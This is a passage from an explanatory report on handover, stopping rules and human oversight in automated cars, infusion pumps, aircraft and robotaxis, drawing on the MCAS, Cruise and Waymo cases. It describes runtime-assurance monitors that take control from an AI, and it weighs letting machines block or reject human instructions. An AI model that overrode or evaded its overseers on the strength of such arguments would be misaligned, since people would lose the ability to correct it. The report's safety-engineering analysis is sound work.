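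The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. A June 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h, according to *UN R157* (2022), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. At that speed a car covers 36.1 metres a second, or about 361 metres in ten seconds. The United Nations text sets a target of no more than 4 m/s² for braking during the manoeuvre, and at that rate the car needs another 163 metres to stop (36.1² ÷ 8).

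| Time after the demand | Distance at 130 km/h | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | A visual signal appears with a sound or vibration, and films or games on the car's screen stop |
| 4 s at the latest | 144 m | The warning escalates and includes a vibration or similar physical cue |
| 10 s at the earliest | 361 m | The minimum-risk manoeuvre begins |
| About 19 s | 524 m | The car comes to a standstill |

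The distances assume the car keeps its speed for the full ten seconds, though it may slow down earlier. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system has to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody takes over. On these figures, that means at least 524 metres before the exit.

A sudden obstacle does not leave the driver ten seconds to take over. If the car detects cargo lying on the road 200 metres ahead, it will reach the cargo in 5.5 seconds. The car therefore has to keep driving during the transition and brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's system suppressed braking and relied on a driver who had about a second left.

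### The rules in 2026

Regulation 157 has applied since 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. A June 2025 supplement changed some details, including limits on lane changes.

Assistance systems that leave the driver in charge come under UN Regulation 171, listed as in force in the Official Journal of the European Union (*UN Regulation No 171*, 2024). Drivers using them must keep watching the road and be ready to act at once, so they cannot count on a ten-second transition. The two kinds of system can feel much the same from the driver's seat, which makes it more important to show clearly which one is active.

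The UN has also been preparing a general regulation on automated driving systems. In January 2026, its working party on automated vehicles considered amendments to adapt older regulations, including 157 and 171, to such systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under one proposal, Regulation 157 would not apply to a lane keeping system approved under the new regulation. The UN planned to vote on the new regulation in June 2026. Regulation 157 took seven months to enter into force after adoption, so the new rules would probably not take effect before 2027, even if the vote succeeded.

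### How quickly and how well drivers take over

Most drivers in experiments respond to a takeover request within ten seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found a mean takeover time of 2.7 seconds. People were faster when the situation was urgent and when the request included a sound or vibration, and slower when they were holding a device such as a phone.

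Some drivers take much longer than average to resume control. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest response was longer than the ten seconds in Regulation 157, and a car travelling at 130 km/h could have stopped in that time. The drivers might have been quicker in an emergency, but it is reasonable to respond calmly to a routine request.

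Takeover time measures only how soon a driver starts to act. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave simulator drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse. Measuring only reaction time would therefore have made the shorter warning look better.

In *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after resuming control. At 130 km/h, a car covers 1.3 to 1.4 kilometres in that time. The drivers were in a simulator, where steering errors have no consequences, so the exact figure may not apply on the road. Still, a driver can take over well within the ten-second limit and then drive badly for half a minute.

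Under Regulation 157, a corrective steering function may fade out gradually after the handover while the driver gets used to steering again. The car must also leave emergency braking and stability control switched on. But when the system issues a demand that the driver take over, it only has to confirm before handing over that the driver is holding the wheel and is either looking at the road or mirrors or has turned their head towards the driving task. This check shows that the driver is ready to steer, but it doesn't test whether they understand why the system issued the demand.

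### Thirty minutes in a nuclear plant

Nuclear designers generally give operators much more time. A common rule is that the plant should need no operator action for the first 30 minutes after a fault. In the safety analysis for the EPR, a European reactor design, the designers assume no action from the control room for 30 minutes and none elsewhere in the plant for an hour. The 30-minute figure is a convention, and some older plants rely on faster action. ONR has a separate safety principle on the time for human intervention. In its guide, ONR also calls for a demonstration that people can feasibly carry out any actions a safety case depends on.

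In a nuclear plant, automatic systems have to shut down the reactor and start the cooling, which gives operators time to work out what has happened. Operators may act sooner, but the safety case cannot depend on it. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling started automatically as designed, but operators misread their instruments and cut it back within the first few minutes. Giving operators more time to decide should make such mistakes less likely, although it does not prevent them.

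Thirty minutes is 180 times the 10 seconds a driver gets. A driver cannot be given anywhere near that long, because a car at 130 km/h would travel 65 kilometres in that time. But both rules require the machine to keep the situation under control while a person gets ready. The infusion controller could do the same by automatically returning to the last safe rate whenever blood pressure fell quickly. The nurse would then no longer have to finish within 480 seconds.

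### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show that an override can exist and still fail. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. A flight-control function called MCAS, which was conventional software with fixed rules, not AI, contributed to both crashes.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It used one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. They had to flip two cutout switches on the central console to keep it off.

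Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. It expected crews to recognise the stabiliser's movement as a runaway, a fault they had trained for, and to respond within about four seconds. But a runaway stabiliser typically moves continuously, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds, stopped and then started again. The false sensor reading also set off other warnings, including a vibrating control column that signals an approaching stall. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to this combination. In a simulator session in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives.

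The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times without identifying it. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The day before, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, with a third pilot in the cockpit. They used the cutout switches and landed safely. The override worked, but whether a crew found it in time depended heavily on who was in the cockpit.

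The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS from the first crash and flipped the switches that disabled it within about a minute of its first activation. By then the aircraft was flying fast with its nose trimmed down. The switches had also disabled the pilots' electric trim, and the hand wheel was too hard to turn. A few minutes later, the crew apparently switched the electric trim back on to raise the nose. MCAS activated again, and they could not recover.

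In TS 8200's terms, the cutout had the wrong span of control. The pilots needed to stop MCAS from moving the stabiliser while keeping their own powered control of it. The previous generation of 737 had separate switches, so pilots could disable the automatic trim and still use their electric trim, but on the MAX either switch cut off both types of trim.

Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares readings from two sensors, activates only once per event and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the column. These changes make the pilots' task easier and make the aircraft less dependent on their doing it within a few seconds.

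### Requirements for a handover

**Only one party should hold authority at any moment.** The system needs a rule for conflicting instructions. Suppose the nurse enters 4.0 just as the controller sends 8.0. If the pump obeys whichever arrives last, she may walk away believing that her rate is in force. Her instruction should win and stay in force until she releases it, and the screen should show who is setting the rate. TS 8200 defines an atomic operation as one that a system either performs completely or not at all. A handover should be atomic, so that there is never a moment when both parties control the rate or neither does. Similarly, under Regulation 157, when the driver switches off the lane keeping system, the car must not switch to another mode that continuously steers or controls the speed, because the driver might wrongly think that the car was still driving.

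When the machine gives up control, it should keep working until a person confirms that they have taken over. If an infusion pump's controller stops adjusting the rate as soon as the alarm sounds, nobody is in charge until a nurse responds. Confirmation should also require some sign of understanding, such as entering a rate, because people silence alarms by habit. When the nurse chooses to take control, delay is the greater danger, so the pump should give her control immediately and show any prompts afterwards.

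**Protection against accidental activation.** Regulation 157 requires protection against switching the system off unintentionally, for example through a double press, a long press or two simultaneous inputs. Holding a button for two seconds barely delays a nurse, but a car at 130 km/h travels 72 metres in that time. The regulation therefore also allows a faster method: a driver who is holding the wheel can take over by braking harder than the system does. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows as the driver brakes, but the system keeps steering and issues a transition demand, so a slip of the foot does not leave the car with nothing steering it.

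The regulation also lets the car reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. This seems inconsistent with the regulation's introduction, which states that the driver can override the system "at any time". The exception could save someone who jerks the wheel on waking up, but it could also stop a driver from swerving around something the sensors have missed. The manufacturer should therefore have to show how often the system is wrong in such cases.

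The machine needs a defined response for when nobody takes over. The lane keeping system stops the car, leaves the hazard lights on and does not move off again without manual input. The infusion controller needs an equally specific plan, with a time limit and a second person to call. Holding the last rate would keep the patient on an overdose if a loose sensor had just made the controller double the rate. The pump could instead return to the last rate set before the signal became unreliable, keep the fixed ceiling in force and call another nurse if the first has not responded within a minute.

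## When should the system keep running, and when should it stop?

The right response to a fault depends mainly on what happens if the system stops. If nobody takes over from a failing AI, an automated car can brake to a halt, but an infusion pump has to keep delivering the sedative.

| System | What a sudden stop does | Response to a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Metal press | Usually no harm, only lost production | Halt at once |
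| Car | No harm in a car park, great danger on a railway crossing | Reach a suitable place, then stop |
| Ventilator | The patient gets no air, and brain damage can begin within minutes | Keep ventilating, if only in a basic mode |
| Aircraft in flight | There is nowhere to stop | Keep flying to an airport |
| Power grid | Hospitals, water pumps and traffic lights lose their supply | Keep supplying as many users as possible |

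Whether it is safe to stop can depend on the circumstances. A press that has closed on a worker's hand has to open rather than freeze in place. An AI function can also be safe to stop when the machine around it must keep running. For example, an AI that suggests shorter routes can switch off while the aircraft keeps flying.

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and degraded operation

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by moving to a safe state. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so the brakes apply if a hose bursts. A computer needs a way to detect its own faults. A common method is to run two channels that make the same calculation and stop the machine if they disagree, regardless of which channel is wrong.

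A fail-operational system must keep delivering its essential function after a fault, so it has to identify the faulty channel. If one channel calculates an infusion rate of 4.0 and another 8.0, a third can outvote the faulty one. Alternatively, the designer can use two self-checking units, so that a faulty unit shuts down and the other carries on. In both designs the channels need separate sensors and power supplies, or a single fault could disable them all.

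Suppose each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a shift, independently of the others. A two-channel system that stops when either channel fails will stop about once in 500 shifts. This is a nuisance for someone operating a press but dangerous for a patient on a ventilator. With three channels and a majority vote, the system loses its function only if two fail, which happens about once in 333,000 shifts (3 × 0.001²). Three copies of one AI model would not achieve this, because they would make the same mistakes and the vote would not catch them.

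Degraded operation lies between stopping and full service. Grid operators cut off some districts to keep the rest of the network running. A twin-engined airliner can fly on one engine, and regulators limit how far its route may go from an airport, often to three hours' flying time. The remaining engine, like any backup, needs to last only until the system reaches a safe state. A car's backup may need to provide half a minute of steering and braking, while a ventilator's battery has to last until staff restore the power or ventilate the patient by hand.

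### A simple stopping rule

Let p be the probability that the system is faulty, C the expected harm of continuing if it is, and S the expected harm of stopping. Continuing then causes an expected harm of pC, so the operator should stop when

pC > S, or equivalently when p > S/C.

For a press with S = 1 and C = 100, the threshold is 1%. An operator who thinks there is a 3% chance that the guard has failed should stop the press, even though the guard is probably fine.

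This also means that an alarm can be worth acting on even when it is nearly always false. Only 1.9% of the alarms from the poor overdose detector described earlier were correct, but an alarm that unreliable would still justify stopping the press.

For the infusion controller, C might also be 100, but a sudden stop can leave the patient awake and pulling at the breathing tube, so S might be 60. The threshold is then 60%, so a nurse following the rule could leave the patient on a controller that is more likely than not to be faulty. That is the correct choice if the only options are to keep running or stop, but the maker should have provided a third, such as a simple fallback controller that returns the pump to the last reliable rate. Suppose the fallback has an expected harm of 2, because the patient may be slightly too sedated or too awake for a while.

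| Probability of a fault | Harm of continuing | Harm of stopping the infusion | Harm of switching to the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 60 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 60 | 2 |
| 55% | 55 | 60 | 2 |

When the fallback is available, it should take over from the controller as soon as the probability of a fault exceeds 2%. A good fallback therefore makes the system safer even if it doesn't improve the AI, because people can reasonably act on much weaker suspicions of a fault.

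The rule depends on p, which can only be estimated, often from the same sensors or model that may be at fault. The operator may also be able to wait thirty seconds and check, which the rule leaves out and which is worthwhile if the harm develops slowly. And because expected harm adds together losses to different people, enough delayed commuters could outweigh one injured pedestrian, a result many people would reject.

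The rule also omits two things that matter for driverless cars. It assumes that stopping does the same harm whether or not the system is faulty, but a car that has misread its surroundings may also choose a bad way to stop. It also treats S as fixed, but S depends on how many cars stop, since fifty cars stopped at a junction can block an ambulance where one would only be an annoyance.

### Runtime assurance

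A fallback often has to take over before a person could decide to use it. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks whether the AI is keeping the system within a safe envelope, a set of conditions known to be acceptable. If the system is about to leave the envelope, the monitor switches control to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified.

The monitor has to switch before the system reaches the limit, because the backup needs time to work. Suppose that a mean blood pressure below 65 mmHg endangers the sedated patient. After the backup cuts the rate, the pressure can go on falling for two minutes by up to 3 mmHg a minute, and the sensor may read 2 mmHg too high. The monitor then has to switch at

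65 + (2 × 3) + 2 = 73 mmHg.

If the AI could resume as soon as the pressure rose above 73, control might switch back and forth repeatedly. The designer therefore sets a higher value for resuming, and on the infusion pump the nurse should also confirm that the AI can resume.

The main advantage of this design is that engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup. Nobody currently knows how to prove that a large neural network will never calculate a dangerous rate.

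The method protects only against dangers that the designer can express as measurable limits. A patient can be far too deeply sedated but have a blood pressure of 80, and the monitor would not react. A wide safety margin also makes the backup take over so often that the hospital gets little benefit from the AI.

The trigger should also be independent of the AI. An article from the IEEE Computer Society recommends that systems reduce their autonomy, revert to deterministic logic or return control to a person when the AI's confidence drops. Low confidence is a sensible additional trigger, but a model can be confident and wrong, so a limit based on a separate blood-pressure sensor is a better main trigger.

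### A machine that acts because the pilot cannot

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, in 2014. Fighter pilots can become disoriented and fly into the ground. They can also lose consciousness in a hard turn, when blood drains from the brain, and then they cannot respond to a warning.

Auto GCAS continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began an escape manoeuvre now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When almost no margin remains, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016, it recovered an F-16 that had gone into a steep dive over Arizona after its student pilot passed out. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

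Its designers gave it three aims, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots who fly low on purpose would switch off a system that kept interfering, and then it would prevent no collisions. The system therefore waits until a conscious pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already.

An override is much less risky when safety does not depend on someone using it. The pilot can override Auto GCAS at any time if the system is wrong, but it protects an unconscious pilot without any action on their part. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots had to find and use an override within seconds to survive a false sensor reading.

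Auto GCAS is conventional software, and its envelope is fairly easy to define because terrain is fixed. Most systems that use AI work in less predictable surroundings.

### The Cruise crash in October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody inside. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what happened from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned:

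| Seconds after the car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car is moving at 18.6 mph; its software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car slows down |
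| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The second movement was a safety measure. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software was designed to either pull the car out of traffic or keep it still after a collision, depending on factors such as who was involved and where the impact was. It triggered a pullover because it had registered a side impact.

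A minimum-risk manoeuvre aims for what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite its name, this only means a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least dangerous option available. A car that stays in its lane for a few minutes blocks traffic and might be hit from behind. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as that, under the stopping rule the car may move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.1%. The car in this case had just hit something that its software had intermittently classified as a pedestrian.

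Koopman argues that the car should have needed clearance from remote staff before moving. That seems right, because the staff connected within five seconds and the car had waited about a twentieth of a second before it moved.

Investigators found no hardware or software failure, so a mechanism triggered only by a component failure would not have helped. The software worked as designed but relied on a wrong interpretation of the scene, even though a side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The car finally stopped because of its spinning wheel, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

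Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and reported that the update would have kept the car still. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

### The San Francisco power outage in December 2025

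On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go.

Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that a car waits until staff have dealt with its request. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, responses slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary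 congestion.

The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it apparently counted each stop as a separate car. It also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentages.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stopped Waymo was in its way, and reinforcements for a fire engine crew that were blocked on their way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it apparently on hold. The largest number of reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because the suspension ended new trips but did not clear the streets.

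SFMTA warns that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. Still, it identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday.

A single car that is unsure about a dark junction can reasonably wait for an answer. The trouble arose because one event made many cars unsure at once, so each stop did more harm than it would have done alone. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In a commentary for Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent. Staff may have to move one particular car before the others can move.

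Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in such requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should reduce the queues. It could also make the junctions less safe if remote staff often used to tell cars to wait, but Waymo has not published how often they did.

### Remote assistance as a shared resource

One remote operator can help many cars because the cars rarely need help, and rarely at the same time. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each asks for help every two hours, operators receive 500 requests an hour. At one minute each, those requests keep 8.3 operators busy on average. A company might employ 12 to allow for busier periods.

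When the power fails, each car sends the operators a request every ten minutes. Handling the resulting 6,000 requests an hour would take 100 operators, but the 12 on duty can answer only 720.

The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car makes no new requests. In a simple model in which requests arrive at random, more than half the fleet has stopped after ten minutes. Eventually only about 120 cars are driving at any moment, and around 870 are waiting. Each car drives for ten minutes and then waits for 72, even though nothing has broken and every operator is working at full speed.

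Hiring 100 operators for a rare event would be expensive. The company can instead reduce the number of requests, prioritise those from cars blocking a junction, or take cars off the road early. It could also set a time limit, so that a car that gets no answer within a minute clears the junction and parks, provided it can do so safely without the answer.

The real numbers are only partly public. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If each request took a minute, the agents would all be busy when each vehicle asked once every 43 minutes. Their real capacity is probably higher, because Waymo states in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that answers take seconds on average and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an agent replies. Waymo also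 states that a car that loses its connection can find a place to pull over, but this protection may not apply to a car in a long queue, which is still connected.

Outsiders can't check whether companies have enough remote operators without knowing how often self-driving cars request their help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for that figure, and all seven refused to provide it, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report also notes that no federal standards govern remote operations.

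### Should a person always have the last word?

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus whose stop arms were out. It sent a remote agent a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to preliminary NTSB findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The car followed the agent's advice, although Waymo's cars can reject such advice.

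The case against giving the machine the last word, as some would, is that people can respond to situations the designers never imagined, and a machine that can refuse an instruction will sometimes refuse a correct one. A person who answers for the outcome should also have the power to change it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), written with power networks, railways and air traffic in mind, takes a similar position, that AI should enhance human decisions and not replace them. European law gives this view some support by requiring that overseers of high-risk AI be able to override and stop it.

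Those who would block or delay some interventions reply that people make mistakes, panic and occasionally mean harm. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into the Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A person may also have no time to judge. Engineers have long built in such limits. Interlocks in electrical substations prevent staff from opening certain switches under load, because the arc could kill them, and train protection systems brake when a driver passes a red signal.

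Aircraft makers disagree about how firm such limits should be. Airbus's flight controls normally keep the aircraft within set limits of bank and pitch whatever the pilot does with the stick. The controls on Boeing's 777 and 787 resist being moved past the limits, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed them. Both makers have good safety records with these designs, so accident statistics are unlikely to settle which approach is better.

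A hard limit might have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot, but only if it could distinguish his descent from an emergency descent after a loss of cabin pressure. Auto GCAS avoids that problem by acting only when almost any pilot would want it to.

It seems reasonable to treat interventions differently depending on whether they move the system toward or away from danger. An infusion pump should lower the sedative rate as soon as a nurse enters the change, but should require a second person's confirmation before raising it above the ceiling. The emergency stop on a press should always work. The stop button on the infusion pump should start the fallback, and ending the infusion completely should take a separate, deliberate step. A manufacturer whose machine blocks an instruction outright should have to show that the machine, using a sensor that does not depend on the AI, assesses the danger more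 reliably than the person does. The draft European standard on oversight lists failures too fast for any human response as a separate topic. In these cases, the automatic protection has to act first and let the person correct it afterwards.

A rule that "the human prevails" also has to specify which human. A remote agent, a passenger and a police officer may want different things from the same car. According to SFMTA, firefighters in San Francisco first try to direct a driverless car with hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's speaker, and take over the vehicle themselves if that fails. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. An officer at a crash scene may have a better claim to final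 authority than a remote agent who sees the scene on a screen.

### The pressure to keep running

Whoever decides when to stop usually bears the full loss from stopping but not all the harm from continuing. In the machine example, S was 1 and C was 100, so the threshold was 1%. Suppose a stop also costs the factory 4 in lost production, and the injured worker bears half the harm of an accident. The factory's own threshold is then 5/50, or 10%. A manager who follows it would keep the press running at a 9% chance of a fault without thinking it reckless.

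The Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people, is an extreme case. After an explosion on that North Sea oil platform, two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline system, which helped feed the fire. The public inquiry found that their managers had been reluctant to shut down production.

Cruise also kept its cars running. Its leaders knew by the morning after the crash that the car had dragged the pedestrian, according to the law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California regulator. They were preoccupied with correcting media reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, 24 days after the crash and two days after California suspended its permit. In its recall report, Cruise attributed about three weeks of the delay to a review of how often the problem could recur. The review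 explains why Cruise did not yet have a precise value for p, but it does not explain why the cars had to stay on the road in the meantime.

Pressure to avoid needless stops, which annoy customers and cities, can also affect the design. Waymo described its confirmation requests as a precaution from its early days and wants its cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively". A few months after the outage, it had to correct the opposite error, recalling 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down for standing water on faster roads but not stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Nothing in the public accounts connects the two problems. But a company that reports only how many unnecessary stops it has eliminated leaves out how often its vehicles failed to stop when they should have.

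Setting the stopping threshold before anyone is under pressure helps, as does giving the power to stop the system to someone who isn't responsible for output. Regulators can also ask for evidence in advance. After Waymo's San Francisco outage, Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. SFMTA wants emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues for it to address in that proceeding.

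## How do accessibility requirements apply to operators and to people affected?

Suppose the nurse who supervises the infusion controller is hard of hearing, and an alarm sounds behind her while she turns another patient. The alarm may have the right priority and leave enough time to act, and she may still miss it. Accessibility (which ISO/IEC 25010 partly covers under inclusivity) matters to people in quite different positions:

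- Disabled operators, such as this nurse, run or supervise a system as part of their job. If they can't perceive or control it, other people can get hurt.
- Disabled users depend on a device or service themselves. Examples are a blind person with an insulin pump and a wheelchair user who orders a driverless taxi.
- People affected by a system may never operate it. A child who steps in front of a driverless car needs the car to detect her, and an accessible screen inside it does nothing for her.

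Accessibility law mostly protects disabled users. It does less for disabled operators and almost nothing for the child.

### Article 16 and its two directives

Under Article 16(l) of the EU AI Act, providers must ensure that high-risk AI systems comply with accessibility requirements in accordance with two directives. The Web Accessibility Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/2102, covers the websites and mobile apps of public-sector bodies. The European Accessibility Act, *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), covers a list of consumer products and services, including phones, ticket machines, banking and online shops.

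The accessibility duty starts on the same postponed dates as Article 14. The Commission's new power to relax the Act for medical devices does not cover Article 16.

The technical detail is in EN 301 549, a European standard for digital products and services. It builds on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) and adds requirements for hardware and other software. According to *EN 301 549 v4.1.1 is final!* (Luken, 2026), edition 4.1.1 came out on 2 September 2026. Ireland's National Disability Authority notes that the edition's baseline is WCAG 2.2 at level AA, the middle of three levels. The Commission still has to check the edition and cite it in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard, according to the European Disability Forum's *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out*.

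It is unclear whether Article 16(l) extends the directives to systems they did not already cover. The law firm Hogan Lovells argues in *EU AI Act* that the requirements apply only where a high-risk system already falls under EU accessibility law. A recital of the EU AI Act supports a broader reading, since it refers to access for everyone "potentially affected by or using" AI. The narrow reading fits the words "in accordance with" in Article 16(l) better, but no court has ruled on it.

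### What remains for a control room or an operating theatre

On the narrow view, very little remains.

| System | Do the directives cover it? |
|---|---|
| Screen of the infusion controller at the bedside | Probably not |
| Browser dashboard for the same controller on a public hospital's intranet | Probably, under the Web Accessibility Directive |
| Console in a private electricity company's control room | No |
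| Insulin pump | Probably not, although the phone that displays its readings is on the list |
| Booking app for a driverless taxi | Probably, as an online shop for rides |
| The taxi's doors, ramp and pedestrian detection | No |

The Web Accessibility Directive covers staff intranets that public bodies have published or substantially revised since September 2019. A public hospital might therefore have to make an infusion rate accessible on its intranet dashboard but not on the pump, even though a nurse is more likely to need it in a hurry at the pump.

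Disabled operators in the EU therefore depend mostly on employment law, which requires employers to make reasonable accommodation unless the burden is disproportionate. The hospital has this duty, but only the maker can change the controller's software. A vibrating pager would be a reasonable accommodation for the nurse, provided the controller can send alarms to one. Hospitals should therefore check whether a controller can support such accommodations before they buy it. Hogan Lovells likewise advises companies to address accessibility in procurement contracts.

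They also point to liability as a separate incentive. A critical warning that a user can't perceive can be a foreseeable risk of harm, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product.

### United States law and its exceptions

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers with at least 15 employees to accommodate disabled workers unless this would cause undue hardship. Its building standards are much weaker for employee work areas than for public areas, and generally require only that a disabled person can approach, enter and leave the work area. A new control room can therefore comply even if a wheelchair user cannot reach the emergency stop, although the employer may have to move the stop after hiring a wheelchair user.

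Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act regulates the technology itself, but only where federal agencies buy or use it. It would cover a monitoring dashboard at a Veterans Affairs hospital but may not cover an infusion pump, because the definition of covered technology depends on a product's principal function, and the pump's is to deliver a drug. Section 508 also exempts national security systems, as well as controls and indicators in spaces that only service personnel visit for maintenance, repair or occasional monitoring. Controls in an unstaffed substation could qualify for the service-space exemption, but those in a control room with operators on every shift should not.

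The ADA's most important exception for taxis is that companies do not have to buy wheelchair-accessible cars. Some states go further. Nevada requires driverless-taxi companies to provide a wheelchair-accessible vehicle on request, according to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (2026). Most companies meet such requests through human-driven services. A powered-wheelchair user petitioned the state to halt Waymo's rollout because the company had no contract with such a service when it received permission for 1,000 cars. Waymo said it would comply with Nevada's requirements.

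### Colour, sound, touch and time

About one in 12 men and one in 200 women of northern European descent have trouble telling red from green, so no safety-critical message should depend on colour alone. Medical alarm lights follow this rule. Under IEC 60601-1-8, the red high-priority light flashes 1.4 to 2.8 times a second and the yellow medium-priority light flashes 0.4 to 0.8 times a second, so a nurse who confuses the colours can still tell the lights apart by how fast they flash.

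Alarms should also reach more than one sense, but adding a second signal achieves little if it is too weak. Litchman, Mirus and colleagues (2025), in *Diabetes Technology Accessibility in Deaf and Hard of Hearing People With Diabetes*, had nine deaf or hard-of-hearing people with diabetes rate the alarms of six insulin pumps and two glucose monitors. The scale ran from 0 (not accessible) to 5 (fully accessible), and these are the median scores:

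| Alarm signal | Insulin pumps | Glucose monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.5 | 2 |
| Vibration | 2 | 2.6 |
| Light | 0.7 | 1.2 |

One participant in a small study couldn't feel a pump's vibration. Several took off their hearing aids at night and worried about sleeping through dangerously low blood sugar. One strapped a phone to their chest to feel it vibrate. The study used a new scale, and it may well overstate how easily people can feel the devices, because most participants felt them in the hand, and a phone on a bedside table is harder to feel. A useful requirement would specify how many sleeping users the alarm has to wake.

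A stop control needs to be within reach and easy to recognise by touch. The ADA building standards, where they apply, require controls that work with one hand, without tight grasping or twisting, and with no more than five pounds of force. A raised button with a distinctive shape and a fixed position helps both a blind user and a nurse who is watching the patient. A stop button that exists only on a touchscreen has no edge to feel. These measures are based on general ergonomics, and there seems to be little direct evidence about stop controls on AI systems.

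Plain language saves everyone time. A nurse knows where to look after reading "Sensor may be loose" but not after reading "input confidence degraded." But simpler English is not always enough. Many deaf Americans' first language is American Sign Language, which has its own grammar. Participants in the study by Litchman and colleagues asked for signed videos that they could open from a code on the packaging.

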